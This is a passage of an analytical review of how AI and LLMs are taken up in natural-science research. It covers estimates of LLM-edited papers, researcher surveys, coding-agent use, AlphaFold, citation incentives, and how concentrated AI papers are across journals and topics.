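The estimates vary at least as much by language as by section. In 2025, the estimate was 37% for papers from mainly English-speaking countries (28% for the United Kingdom) and 72% for papers from other countries (85% for South Korea). A discipline's share will therefore depend partly on where its researchers live.

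An important weakness of these estimates is that they assume people would have kept writing as the trend from 2018 to 2022 predicts. Someone who reads a lot of LLM-edited papers may start to write "crucial" more often, which would make the estimate too high. Others now avoid words known as signs of ChatGPT. Gray reports that several of these words stopped spreading or became rarer after studies drew attention to them in March and April 2024.

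A moderate error in the human frequency wouldn't change the conclusion. If 97.8% of papers contain at least one word from the group and the expected human frequency is 80%, the estimate is 0.178 / 0.2, or 89%. If imitation had raised the true human frequency to 90%, the correct estimate would be 78%. It would fall to 56% only if the human frequency were 95%. Holzwarth and colleagues also tested their method on simulated papers and recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but the simulation used a known human frequency, so it couldn't test the effect of an error in that frequency.

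Word frequencies also can't distinguish a Korean chemist who had a chatbot translate her own draft from someone who had one write the whole paper. They don't show whether either person used an LLM in the research itself.

### What researchers say in surveys

In surveys, researchers can report AI use that leaves no trace in their papers. Ithaka S+R, a research organisation that studies higher education, surveyed US university faculty in February and March 2024. It invited 90,091 people and received 2,459 complete responses, a response rate of 2.7%. The respondents included 770 biomedical researchers, about 3% of the biomedical researchers invited.

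Sixty-three percent of the biomedical researchers had used generative AI in their research at some point. But when Ithaka S+R asked about current use, 60% said they didn't use it and only 7% said they used it regularly. The most common task was checking grammar (31%), followed by getting information from the scientific literature (25%) and administrative writing such as emails (22%). Just 5% had tried having it write a manuscript.

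Ithaka S+R gives a margin of error of 3 percentage points for this group. That figure covers only chance variation, and a low response rate can cause a larger error. If people who had tried generative AI were twice as likely to respond as those who hadn't, the true share would be 46% instead of 63%.

Holzwarth and colleagues collected the results of other surveys, including those by the journal Nature and the publisher Wiley:

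| Survey | Conducted | Respondents | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nature | 2023 | 1,659 | Help with writing manuscripts | 21% |
| Wiley | March–April 2024 | 1,043 | Proofreading and editing | 38% |
| Nature | March–May 2024 | 5,229 | Editing their own paper | 28% |
| Nature | March–May 2024 | 5,229 | Writing a first draft | 8% |
| Wiley | July–August 2025 | 341–557 | Writing assistance of any kind | Over 70% |

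Nature's larger survey and Wiley's first one were published in 2025 but describe the spring of 2024. Wiley's results suggest that use nearly doubled by the summer of 2025, but the later survey used a broader question and a smaller sample, so the real increase may be smaller. These samples also mix disciplines, and Wiley's 2025 survey included people in healthcare.

### Coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that writes, runs and corrects code with little supervision. Researchers can use one to clean data, fit a model and draw charts, so it can affect results much more directly than a grammar check. They seldom have a reason to mention it in a paper's abstract.

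In *How Do Scientists Use Claude Code?*, Yang (2026) searched scientists' public code for traces of Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic that by default lists itself as a co-author of the changes it makes. The search covered 15,933 scientists who had recent peer-reviewed papers and had linked their ORCID record to an active account on GitHub, a site for sharing code. By February 2026, 331 of them (2.1%) had used Claude Code. The share ranged from about 1.4% in mathematics and environmental science to 3.4% among economists and social scientists, so most natural sciences presumably fall in between.

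This is a minimum for the people Yang examined, because it leaves out private code, other companies' agents and anyone who turned off the co-author line. But scientists who share code on GitHub program more than most, so the proportion among all scientists could be lower. Yang projected that use would reach about 10% by the end of 2026 if growth continued at the same rate, although that is a long extrapolation from a few hundred users.

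### Why surveys show majorities and abstracts a few percent

Most of the figures for biomedicine in 2024 are compatible, even though they range from 1% to 63%:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| US biomedical faculty who had ever used generative AI in research | 63% |
| Biomedical papers with signs of LLM-assisted writing | 52% |
| Biomedical abstracts with such signs | 31% |
| US biomedical faculty who used generative AI regularly | 7% |
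| Biology papers that used or customised a foundation model | 1.7% |
| Medical papers that used or customised a foundation model | 1.0% |

The top row includes anyone who has tried a chatbot even once. The bottom two rows include only researchers who used a foundation model in a study, published the study and cited the model. Most of the tasks in the Ithaka S+R survey would never count towards those two rows. Journals expect authors to report what readers need to interpret and repeat the work, as *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* notes, and that doesn't include a grammar check.

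Half of papers showed signs of LLM help even though only 7% of faculty were regular users, partly because most papers have several authors and only one of them has to paste a paragraph into ChatGPT. If seven authors each had a 10% chance of doing so, 52% of papers would contain some LLM-edited text. In practice, one or two people often do most of the writing, and they are more likely to be doctoral students than the senior faculty who dominated the survey. The survey also covered only the United States, while the papers came from all over the world, including countries where LLM use is much higher.

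Researchers may also be reluctant to admit to using AI. He and Bu found that about 70% of 5,114 leading journals had an AI policy in early 2025, and nearly all of these policies required authors to disclose AI use. AI-written text increased just as fast in these journals as in those without a policy. They also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that only 76 disclosed using AI for writing. The disclosure rate had risen to 0.43% by the first quarter of 2025, but there was still only about one disclosure for every 40 papers with statistical signs of AI use.

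The true disclosure rate is probably somewhat higher than He and Bu found, because they searched the methods and acknowledgements, while some journals ask for a separate statement before the references. Some undisclosed use is also within the rules. According to Gray, the most widely accepted view is that authors needn't disclose copyediting, which leaves them to decide what counts as copyediting.

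### A change in methods or in writing?

So far, the large language model era has changed scientific writing much more than the methods that papers report. LLM-assisted text spread from almost no biomedical papers to most of them in three years. Over a longer period, foundation models of all kinds reached only 1.5% of papers, and many of those papers used image models older than ChatGPT.

LLM-assisted writing may also distort the measured share of papers that use AI as a method. Kusumegi and colleagues compared researchers' output before and after their first preprint with signs of LLM use. Relative to similar researchers without such signs, their output rose by 36% on arXiv, by 53% on the biology server bioRxiv and by 60% on SSRN, which mainly covers the social sciences. These estimates may be too high, because people are more likely to be flagged when they are posting more preprints. But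 if LLMs helped a discipline publish 20% more papers and none of the extra papers used AI as a method, a share of 1.8% would fall to 1.5%, even though the number of researchers using AI as a method had not changed.

LLMs could also raise the count of AI papers, because a chatbot that condenses a long paper into an abstract may mention a machine-learning step that the authors would have left out. Some of the faster growth in AI papers after 2023 could come from abstracts like this. Researchers could test this by comparing abstracts with methods sections from before and after ChatGPT, separately for papers with and without signs of LLM editing.

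When researchers use an LLM to write code, it is hard to separate writing from method. If an LLM writes the script that selects which measurements to exclude, it has shaped the result, even if the paper describes only the statistical test. Jedlička describes newer AI agents, such as Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that go further by helping to generate hypotheses and design experiments. Researchers who use one of these will probably say so in the abstract, because it makes the study stand out. Those who let a coding agent do the analysis have less reason to mention it, so counts of AI papers could almost entirely miss even a large change in everyday research.

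## Why did some disciplines take up AI sooner than others?

From 1980 to 2025, the share of papers using AI grew almost five times as much in biology as in geology. Disciplines differ in how much data they have, how much contact they have with AI experts, how well AI suits their problems and perhaps how well AI papers are rewarded. The evidence is strongest that data and ready-made tools such as AlphaFold made a difference. There are too few disciplines to separate these causes by comparing one discipline with another, so most studies compare research topics or individual scientists.

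### Data

Machine learning should be easier to use in topics with plenty of data. Across the 1,883 topics that Hao and colleagues compared, the correlation between the share of AI papers and the frequency of words such as "data" rose from 0.24 in the machine learning era to 0.43 in the large language model era. A straight-line relationship therefore accounts for about 6% of the variation in the earlier era and 18% in the later one (the squares of the correlations).

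Counting the word "data" in abstracts is a rough way to measure how much data there is. A clinical abstract may mention "data from 40 patients", while a genetics abstract may describe half a million genomes without using the word. Random errors like these would make the link look weaker than it is.

AI papers tend to mention data anyway, which is a more serious problem. Hao and colleagues left AI papers out when they measured each topic's citations, but they don't mention doing so for the word count.

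A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Assume that AI abstracts are 40 percentage points more likely than others to contain a data word, and that the figure for non-AI abstracts varies between topics with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the AI share has a standard deviation of s points and has nothing to do with how much data a topic really has, then

correlation = 0.4 × s / √(10² + (0.4 × s)²)

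When s is 3 points, the correlation is 0.12. A correlation of 0.43 would require an s of about 12 points, which is large when only around 2% of papers use AI, although a few topics may consist largely of AI papers. The overlap probably inflates the correlation and contributes to its rise, but is unlikely to explain all of it.

A better test would be to count the words only in papers published before AI reached a topic. This would also address the possibility that the AI came first, since a team may collect a dataset in order to train a neural network.

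### Popularity, novelty and funding

AI could also have spread first to topics that were already popular, or to those where new ideas were replacing old ones. Hao and colleagues measured popularity by the average citations of a topic's non-AI papers, and novelty by their disruption score. The usual formula for a single paper is

disruption = (A − B) / (A + B + C)

where A is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, B is the number that cite both, and C is the number that cite only its references. A score near 1 means that later researchers cite the paper instead of the work it built on. A score near −1 means that they cite it alongside that work.

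Neither measure had a correlation above 0.1 with AI use in any era, so each accounts for less than 1% of the differences between topics. The same was true of funding. Hao and colleagues used 31.1 million funding records to measure how often a topic's AI papers had a funder, compared with the average, but this doesn't show how much money the topic has. A well-funded area of cancer research can afford programmers and graphics processors even if funding agencies show no preference for AI, so money could still be a reason why some disciplines adopted AI early.

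### People

Bianchini, Müller and Pelletier (2023), in *Drivers and Barriers of AI Adoption and Use in Scientific Research*, used OpenAlex papers from 1980 to 2020 to study which scientists take up AI. They formed 23,918 pairs, each matching a scientist who first used AI between 2012 and 2020 with one in the same field and cohort who hadn't used it.

The adopters' publication records more often showed what Bianchini and colleagues call a "taste for exploration". The adopters also tended to work at institutions with highly cited research and a history of publishing on AI. The table shows how their networks and institutions affected the odds of adoption, meaning the probability of adopting AI divided by the probability of not doing so.

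| Difference between two scientists | Change in the odds of adopting AI |
|---|---|
| 10% more collaborators with AI experience | +8% |
| 10% more early-career collaborators | +5% |
| 10% more collaborators in computer science | +1% |
| 10% more collaborators in their own field | −12% |
| An institution that specialises in AI | +80% |

The first four rows come from coefficients on a logarithmic scale, where 10% more collaborators multiplies the odds by 1.1 to the power of the coefficient. The coefficient for collaborators with AI experience is about 0.8, so 10% more of them multiplies the odds by 1.1^0.8, or about 1.08. The percentages in the paper's text differ because they are based on a misreading of these coefficients.

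The effects can be larger than they look because a 10% difference is small. Doubling the number of collaborators with AI experience would raise the odds by about 74%, while doubling the number of computer scientists would raise them by only about 7%. Knowing someone who has used AI in research seems to matter much more than knowing a computer scientist.

The two scientists in each pair share a field, so the comparison can't directly explain why one field adopted AI before another. But it suggests how a small head start could grow, since each new user becomes an experienced collaborator for others. Bianchini and colleagues found similar patterns across disciplines, except that access to high-performance computing was important in chemistry and the medical sciences but less so elsewhere.

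Cause and effect may also be reversed in some of these links, because a scientist who already plans to use AI has a reason to seek out experienced collaborators. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, describe a 2024 study by Cavalli of laboratories working on protein prediction. Laboratories led by life scientists hired more computer scientists after the first AlphaFold, an AI breakthrough, came out in 2018.

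In their preprint *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research*, Gao and Wang (2023) used 4.2 million university syllabuses to estimate how much AI each discipline teaches. Across disciplines other than computer science, mathematics and engineering, the correlation between AI teaching and AI use was 0.493 (P = 0.074). They conclude that AI training has not kept up with AI's role in research.

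The correlation is weak evidence for that conclusion. The P-value implies that only 14 disciplines remained, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.81, which includes both no relationship and a strong one. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that disciplines teach enough AI, because they could all teach too little. *Who Uses AI in Research, and for What?* (Chugunova, Harhoff and colleagues, 2025), a survey at two German research organisations, gives more direct evidence that training matters. It reports that using AI effectively takes both hands-on experience and dedicated learning resources.

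Gao and Wang found a much stronger correlation, 0.841, between a discipline's AI use and how often its researchers write AI papers with computer scientists. About 40% of AI papers outside computer science had only authors from the discipline itself, and about a third were collaborations. The strong correlation seems to conflict with the small effect of computer scientists in the matched pairs. One explanation is that many computer scientists start working with researchers when those researchers start using AI, so they would count as co-authors of the first AI paper but not as earlier contacts.

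### Fit between methods and problems

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) describe AI as a way to search very large numbers of possible combinations. They expect its benefits to vary between disciplines, and contrast data-rich biology with physics, where few observations contradict existing theory. Hao and colleagues' rankings of AI methods give some idea of which problems each discipline used AI for.

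| Discipline | Top method, 1980–1990 | Top method, 1991–2000 | Top method, 2001–2005 | Second method, early 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Expert systems | Expert systems | Artificial neural networks | Support vector machines |
| Chemistry | Logistic regression | Principal component analysis | Principal component analysis | Principal component analysis |
| Geology | Expert systems | Artificial neural networks | Support vector machines | Long short-term memory networks |
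| Biology | Artificial neural networks | Artificial neural networks | Artificial neural networks | Support vector machines |

Medicine used expert systems for longer than any other discipline, and they remained among its leading AI methods until 2015. Physicians already reasoned from symptoms to diagnoses with rules that programmers could write down. Convolutional neural networks have ranked first since 2016, and radiology and medical imaging are among the most common topics of medical AI papers. By then, hospitals had large stores of digital scans, many with a specialist's written diagnosis that could serve as the correct answer in training.

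Chemists were already using statistics to interpret spectra before machine learning became popular. Principal component analysis was still second on their list of methods in early 2025. Whether chemistry took up AI early therefore depends partly on whether these statistical methods count as AI.

In geology, the only methods listed for the 1980s were expert systems and knowledge bases. PROSPECTOR, a well-known expert system from the late 1970s, used rules from geologists to judge whether a site might contain ore. By 2021, the top three methods were all deep neural networks. Convolutional networks suit satellite photographs and images of underground rock layers, while long short-term memory networks suit measurements over time, such as river levels or ground motion.

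Biology was the only one of the six disciplines where artificial neural networks ranked first in the 1980s. Its list also includes Hebbian learning, a rule that strengthens the connection between two neurons when both are active together. Some of these papers were probably about modelling the brain rather than analysing data. If so, biology started early partly because neuroscience inspired neural networks. Biologists later often used hidden Markov models, which suit DNA and proteins because they process a sequence one position at a time.

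These differences shrank with deep learning. From 2016 to 2020, convolutional networks ranked first in all six disciplines, probably because almost every science produces images. Materials science has since moved to graph neural networks, which can represent a material as atoms and the links between them.

The rankings show which methods a discipline prefers, but not how much it uses AI. In a preprint, Gao and Wang tried to measure more directly how well AI fits each discipline's work. They took verb-noun pairs, such as "detect object", from the titles of AI papers and patents to represent what AI can do, then measured how often the same pairs appear in the titles of each discipline's papers.

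By this measure, disciplines differ considerably in how much they use AI but relatively little in how much it could help them. If the measure is right, a poor fit between AI and a discipline's work is not the main reason some adopted it late. But the method may make disciplines look more alike than they are, because a pair such as "improve prediction" can describe very different work in medicine and geology.

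Fit seems to matter more within disciplines. Subfields that AI could help more than others in their discipline also tended to use it more, with a correlation of 0.891. However, titles of papers that already use AI contribute to the scores for both potential benefit and use, which makes the correlation too high, as with data.

Hao and colleagues argue that AI's uneven spread isn't due to some topics being naturally better suited to it. They note that AI papers receive more citations from non-AI papers than from other AI papers, and infer that the two groups study similar topics. But non-AI papers outnumber AI papers by more than a hundred to one, so they could easily supply most of the citations even if the two groups studied different topics. A geneticist may also cite an AI paper for its results while working on a problem that AI can't help with.

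### AlphaFold

AlphaFold had a suitable problem and an unusually good dataset. DeepMind trained it on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that biologists have filled since the 1970s. Hill and Stein count about 130,000 unique structures, each of which can take months or years to determine and cost $100,000 or more. At that price, repeating the work would cost at least $13 billion. Few other disciplines have decades of correct answers to one well-defined question, recorded in a standard format.

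Most biologists also didn't have to do any machine learning themselves. In July 2021, a free database gave them access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures, and it later grew to more than 200 million.

In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) traced citations to the three main AlphaFold 2 papers. Google DeepMind supported the study, but their employer, the Innovation Growth Lab, kept control of the methodology.

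| Papers counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Cite a main AlphaFold 2 paper | Nearly 41,000 |
| Cite one for its method | About 28,000 |
| Cite one directly, or cite a paper linked to it | 550,000 |
| Use elements of AlphaFold 2 in their methods, according to the study | 218,000 |

Google DeepMind (2025) gives a similar figure for direct citations, more than 35,000. The indirect total is less certain, because the study's summary counts 550,000 linked papers in all, while a later section counts 640,000 indirect ones alone. The 218,000 figure fits the smaller total better. If 68% of the direct papers and 38% of the indirect ones cite for method, as the study reports, a total of 550,000 gives about 221,000.

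The 28,000 papers are a better guide to how many studies used AlphaFold. If an immunologist borrows a purification technique from a paper that used AlphaFold, the citation would look methodological even though the immunologist used no prediction. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson acknowledge that their approach probably overestimates how intensively researchers use the tool.

Even 28,000 papers would equal 9% of the AI-augmented papers that Hao and colleagues found in six disciplines over 45 years. Many of the 28,000 are probably missing from that count. A microbiologist might look up an enzyme's predicted shape, use it to choose which parts to alter, and then write an abstract about how the altered enzyme behaves, with nothing in it to suggest machine learning.

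Scientists who determine structures by experiment also use the predictions. To turn their measurements into a three-dimensional model, they can start from the known structure of a similar protein or from a predicted one. Hill and Stein found that this approach became much more common after AlphaFold, mainly for proteins without a similar experimental structure. The abstract of such a paper would naturally describe the new structure, and the prediction might appear only in the methods section.

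Counts based on abstracts may therefore underestimate AI use since 2021 more in biology than in other disciplines, because a biologist who spends two minutes looking up a structure has little reason to mention it in the abstract.

Hill and Stein also tested whether AlphaFold changed what researchers study. They used a database of about 570,000 proteins, only 8% of which had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. The proteins that already had a structure gained little from the predictions, so they served as a comparison group for the other 92%. After AlphaFold's release, basic research on the proteins without a structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to the comparison group. New papers about them were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold.

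This is stronger evidence than a correlation between topics, because the release was sudden and affected some proteins far more than others. It shows that researchers responded quickly when someone else had done the machine learning for them. But the release can't explain why AI use in biology grew before 2021. Hill and Stein also found no similar increase in early-stage drug research, so even a free and accurate tool didn't change neighbouring fields as quickly.

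Free tools may also make a researcher's institution less important. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025), in *AI-qualizing Science*, found that AlphaFold benefited protein researchers at lower-ranked universities, as measured by their share of publications in top journals. By contrast, in Bianchini and colleagues' matched pairs, early users of AI tended to come from institutions with highly cited research. Many of these early users probably had to build or adapt their own models, which takes more expertise and equipment than searching a database.

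### Citations as an incentive

Hao and colleagues report that AI papers receive, on average, 98.70% more citations a year than other papers. They suggest that this and other career benefits "may be a driving force" behind the faster adoption of AI. Citations can affect researchers' hiring and funding.

The average citation advantage of AI papers is larger than a typical researcher could expect. At the top 1% mark, AI papers receive 152% more citations than non-AI papers, but at the top 5% mark the difference is only 48%. The share of papers with fewer than three citations a year is 2.49% lower for AI papers. Much of the average advantage therefore comes from a small number of very highly cited papers.

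The advantage may also have little to do with AI itself, since scientists who use AI may already have been more successful. Hill and Stein cite a 2026 study by Yu in which highly productive structural biologists were more likely to adopt AlphaFold. When Hao and colleagues compared matched researchers, the difference in citations shrank considerably, and they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Popular topics are probably not the main explanation, because a topic's AI share is almost unrelated to the citations of its non-AI papers.

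Comparing AI users with non-users can be misleading, as research on AlphaFold shows. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted experimental structures at a rate 45% to 49% higher than non-users. Yet Hill and Stein found almost no change in the total rate at which scientists determined structures. If a fifth of these scientists had used AlphaFold and increased their output by 45% because of it, the total should have risen by about 9%, unless others produced less. It seems more likely that many users would have submitted more structures even without AlphaFold.

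New methods of any kind may attract citations. In the same study by Ampudia Vicente and Richardson, papers that built on AlphaFold 2 received 28.9% more citations than ordinary structural biology papers. Papers that built on other recent advances, including some that didn't involve AI, had a similar advantage, so a scientist who wanted more citations could have done about as well by choosing one of those advances.

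Even if using AI brings more citations, that wouldn't show that researchers adopt it for this reason. They may use a neural network because it counts cells faster, and only later find that the paper is widely cited. Gao and Wang found the largest citation advantage in the disciplines that use AI least, whereas one might expect the reverse if citations were the main motive. Citations could still be an incentive, because the advantage could shrink as AI papers become common and stand out less. Testing this would require following topics over time to see whether researchers take up AI faster after its citation advantage grows.

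## Has AI spread through whole disciplines or stayed in a few topics and journals?

AI papers now appear in a growing range of journals in every natural science, but they are still concentrated in fewer topics than other papers are. A discipline's average share of AI papers doesn't show whether AI is used across many journals or only a few. Suppose a discipline has 100 journals that each publish 100 papers a year, and 1% of the papers in every journal use AI. If publishers launch four more journals of the same size that accept only AI papers, the discipline's share rises to 4.8%, even though the share in the original 100 journals is still 1%.

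### How evenly is AI spread across journals?

Duede and colleagues tested for this kind of growth. For each field and year, they calculated the percentage of AI-engaged papers in every journal and conference. They then measured how unequal the percentages were with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for incomes. If n journals are sorted from the lowest percentage to the highest, and x_i is the percentage in the i-th journal, then

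G = sum of (2i − n − 1) × x_i / (n × sum of x_i)

ubiquity = 1 − G

With four journals, the multipliers (2i − n − 1) are −3, −1, 1 and 3. The three invented cases below all average 2%.

| AI papers in the four journals | Calculation | G | Ubiquity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0%, 0%, 0%, 8% | (3 × 8) / (4 × 8) | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0%, 1%, 2%, 5% | (−1 + 2 + 15) / (4 × 8) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2%, 2%, 2%, 2% | 0 / (4 × 8) | 0 | 1 |

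Duede and colleagues say G equals 1 when one journal publishes all the AI papers, but for a field with n journals their formula gives 1 − 1/n. That is 0.75 for four journals and close to 1 for the hundreds in a real field.

When every journal that publishes AI papers has the same percentage of them, ubiquity is the fraction of journals that publish any. It averaged 0.15 across all 20 fields from 1985 to 2022, as if 15% of journals had equal percentages of AI papers and the rest had none. But ubiquity has risen substantially since 1985, and in the last decade it rose rapidly in every field, including all six natural sciences. New AI journals would have lowered it instead. In the example with four new AI journals, ubiquity falls from 1 to 0.24.

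Part of the rise, though, is probably just a result of AI papers becoming more common. When they are rare, most journals publish none in a given year, even if every journal is equally willing to publish them. The next table assumes many journals with 100 papers each, and AI papers distributed among them at random.

| AI papers in the field | Journals with no AI papers | Ubiquity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.09 |
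| 1% | 37% | 0.48 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.75 |

Ubiquity rises eightfold here only because AI papers become more common. Duede and colleagues don't correct for this, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase reflects journals becoming more willing to publish AI research. The low average of 0.15 is more informative. If AI papers were distributed at random, ubiquity would be 0.48 even if they made up just 1% of all papers. The lower average suggests that AI papers were concentrated, although the many journals with fewer than 100 papers a year would also lower it.

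Castro-Torres and colleagues also criticize the measure because it counts papers that only discuss AI as AI-engaged. Such a paper could appear in almost any journal, including one that has never published a study using AI. Duede and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the use of AI in research has become more widespread.

There is some evidence that AI has spread through whole disciplines. Hao and colleagues, who tried to count only papers that use AI, divided 11,098 journals into four groups by their ranking in the Journal Citation Reports. Among papers published before 2021, the percentage using AI rose in all four groups. It was 18.60% higher in the top group than in journals overall, so the growth didn't come only from obscure new titles. But each group contains nearly 3,000 journals, and a few specialised ones could account for much of the growth within it.

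### Have AI papers grown apart from their own fields?

Duede and colleagues also asked whether AI-engaged papers resemble the rest of their field. They used SPECTER2, a language model that turns a paper's title and abstract into a vector, or long list of numbers. The model was trained to give similar vectors to papers that cite each other. For each field and year, they averaged the vectors of AI-engaged papers and those of all other papers separately, then compared the two averages using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

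The table gives the percentage change in similarity since 1985.

| Field | Its AI papers and computer science AI papers | Its other papers and computer science AI papers | Its AI papers and its other papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +27.8% | +15.3% | −2.0% |
| Chemistry | +42.9% | +14.0% | −6.4% |
| Geology | +26.6% | +12.8% | −9.1% |
| Materials science | +42.9% | +5.0% | −9.6% |
| Medicine | +37.4% | +25.3% | −6.2% |
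| Physics | +28.6% | +10.2% | −5.3% |

In all six sciences, AI papers became more like AI papers in computer science and less like other papers in their own field. Duede and colleagues compare AI and traditional research to oil and water, which spread over the same surface without mixing.

AI papers in the sciences still resemble other papers in their own field more than they resemble computer science. Across all fields and years, the average similarity between a field's AI papers and its other papers was 0.94, against 0.71 between its AI papers and those in computer science. Both the AI papers and the other papers in each science moved closer to computer science over time, but the other papers moved more slowly.

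Using a regression, Duede and colleagues found that ubiquity tended to be higher when a field's AI papers were less like its other papers. Their model controls for permanent differences between fields but not for trends that all fields share. Ubiquity has risen and similarity has fallen in almost every field, so the two would be correlated even if they had nothing to do with each other. The model also explains only 12% of the variation in ubiquity.

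Castro-Torres and colleagues found a similar tie to computer science in citations. Almost 75% of papers that use AI as a method cite at least one computer science paper, compared with under 30% of other papers. Much of this gap is expected, because a biologist who trains a neural network will often cite the computer scientists who developed the method. Apart from computer science, AI papers were no more likely than other papers to cite work from outside their own field, except in a few areas of medicine such as cardiology and surgery.

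Between a third and a half of AI papers also mention a linear model from conventional statistics, such as linear or logistic regression, compared with about a quarter of papers that use other methods. Some researchers probably use the linear model as a benchmark for the AI, while others may add AI to an analysis they would have done anyway. Either practice would be evidence that AI research is still connected to the rest of its field.

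### How many topics does AI reach?

AI use varies widely within a discipline. Castro-Torres and colleagues counted only papers that report a research method. They found that 10% of these papers in neuroscience used AI in 2024, compared with fewer than 1% in ecology and between 3% and 4% in most areas of medicine.

Within each field, AI papers were also more concentrated in a few topics than other papers were. The five most common topics among AI papers made up a larger share of those papers than the top five among other papers did, typically by about 20 percentage points. Shannon entropy, which takes every topic into account, gave the same result.

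OpenAlex defines some of its topics partly by method, such as "Machine Learning in Materials Science", so AI papers in that discipline will be grouped there whatever materials they are about. The comparison group, "non-AI methods", covers everything from interviews to mass spectrometry, and papers using any single technique would probably look concentrated beside that mixture. Electron microscopy papers, for example, will mostly be about things too small to see with light. Comparing AI with another widely used technique would be more informative.

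### Knowledge extent

Hao and colleagues avoid topic labels by placing papers on a map of meanings. They also use SPECTER2, whose 768 numbers per paper serve as coordinates. They draw 1,000 AI papers from a discipline at random, find the average position, and measure the distance from there to the paper furthest away:

knowledge extent = largest distance between any paper in the sample and the sample's average position

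They do the same for 1,000 papers without AI, and repeat the whole procedure 1,000 times. The samples must be the same size because a larger one is more likely to include a very distant paper. The median extent was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

The 4.63% is a difference in distance, not in the number of topics, although the study's abstract describes it as a reduction in the "volume of scientific topics". It compares two groups of papers, not science before and after AI. Only 0.75% of the papers in the study use AI, so even if they all dealt with a single topic, the other 99.25% could cover as wide a range of topics as before. AI would narrow a whole discipline only if it drew many researchers away from other topics.

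A single paper determines the extent of each sample, and the other 999 could be tightly packed or widely scattered without changing it. Repeating the draw reduces the effect of chance, but not the effect of a few odd records. Suppose that one in every 1,000 non-AI papers is a misfiled conference notice or an essay on the history of chemistry, and that the AI papers include none. About 63% of the non-AI samples would then contain at least one such record, and because that is more than half, these records could determine the median extent.

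Two of Hao and colleagues' other results partly address this. The AI papers also had lower entropy, which measures how evenly papers are spread over the map and doesn't depend on one distant paper. The contraction also appeared among papers listed in the Web of Science, which presumably has fewer odd records. The finding that AI papers are more clustered is therefore more reliable than the exact figure of 4.63%.

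### Do AI papers share topics or only vocabulary?

It is less clear whether the clustering reflects shared topics. A Google DeepMind employee commented on Programmable Mutter, the political scientist Henry Farrell's newsletter, that a classifier trained to find AI papers will pick out papers with a shared technical vocabulary. These papers will sit close together on a map built from their wording. A study of earthquakes and a study of river levels may look alike because both abstracts describe training a neural network. Duede and colleagues' comparison with computer science has the same problem, because they chose papers by AI terms and used the same language model.

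Farrell replied briefly that he took the study to be about how scientists currently use AI, not what AI must do to science. Neither his reply nor the robustness tests by Hao and colleagues address the point about vocabulary. Hao and colleagues tried fewer dimensions, another measure of distance and only papers from 2023 onwards. They could test the point by deleting the AI terms from the abstracts, recalculating the map and checking whether the gap remains.

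The same commenter suggested that AI papers may be narrower because AI suits only some areas. Hao and colleagues had tested a version of this idea by sorting topics into ten tiers, using factors such as how much data they have and how often their papers are cited. Within every tier, AI papers covered a narrower range than other papers. But each tier contains nearly 200 of the 1,883 topics, and AI could still suit only a few of them.

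Hao and colleagues also found some evidence of widening. Papers citing an AI paper were spread 3.46% further from it on the map than papers citing a non-AI paper were from theirs. Papers citing the same AI paper were also 22% less likely to cite each other, which Hao and colleagues interpret as crowds of researchers working on the same popular problems without engaging with one another. The commenter thought the spread was wider because AI papers supply tools that are useful in many areas. This could also explain why the citing papers cite each other less, since a botanist and a cancer researcher who both use a program for counting cells have little reason to cite each other.

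Hao and colleagues compared pairs of papers that cite each other with pairs that cite the same work but not each other. The closest pairs of the second kind were 76.51% closer together than the closest pairs of the first, which they present as evidence of overlapping work. But they sampled about ten times as many pairs of the second kind, and a larger sample will usually contain a closer pair by chance. Duplicate records of a paper would also look like a perfect overlap.

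### Has science as a whole become narrower?

If AI were pulling whole disciplines towards a few topics, papers in general should be growing more alike. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026), Bekkerman, Li and colleagues looked for this trend across the full text of 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. For each year, they compared the technical terms in pairs of papers, using a distance that runs from 0 (identical use) to 1 (no terms in common).

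The average distance stayed almost flat in physics and mathematics. In computer science it fell steadily, but the fall began well before 2022. Bekkerman and colleagues traced most of the decline in the health and life sciences to standard passages about licences, data sharing and authors' contributions, which more and more journals now require. That decline had steepened after ChatGPT's release, which seemed to confirm the fears of AI's critics, but when the team removed 105 such phrases, the trend was much closer to those in physics and mathematics.

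This is good evidence against a large narrowing in physics or biomedicine, but it could easily miss a small one. If 2% of papers use AI, only 0.04% of random pairs consist of two AI papers. Even if all the AI papers were on the same topic, the average would hardly change.

Marginal Revolution's *Claims about AI and science* (2026) points out that a narrower range of topics isn't necessarily bad. Hao and colleagues accept that concentrated attention can help researchers replicate results and reach practical solutions sooner. They also compared 252 subfields and found almost no correlation between a subfield's knowledge extent and how often its papers are cited or how disruptive they are. They conclude that diversity does no harm, but the result is no evidence that it helps either.

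Individual AI papers can be original even if the group as a whole is narrow. For example, a thousand papers could each be the first to apply a neural network to a particular kind of rock and still resemble one another. Ding and colleagues found that AI papers were 5.5 to 10.2 percentage points more likely than others to rank in the top tenth for creativity, which they define as novelty combined with impact. Some of this advantage may come from the citations AI papers attract. Papers that apply existing AI models did best at combining existing knowledge in unusual ways and less well at introducing new terms.

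### Many journals, few topics

AI can spread across many journals while staying within a few topics, because most journals cover many topics. Suppose journals of cardiology, oncology and neurology each publish 5% AI papers, all about reading scans. Ubiquity is then at its maximum of 1, although AI has reached only one kind of problem. Duede and colleagues use journals as a stand-in for subdisciplines, which works in this example but gives little information about the range of questions within each one.

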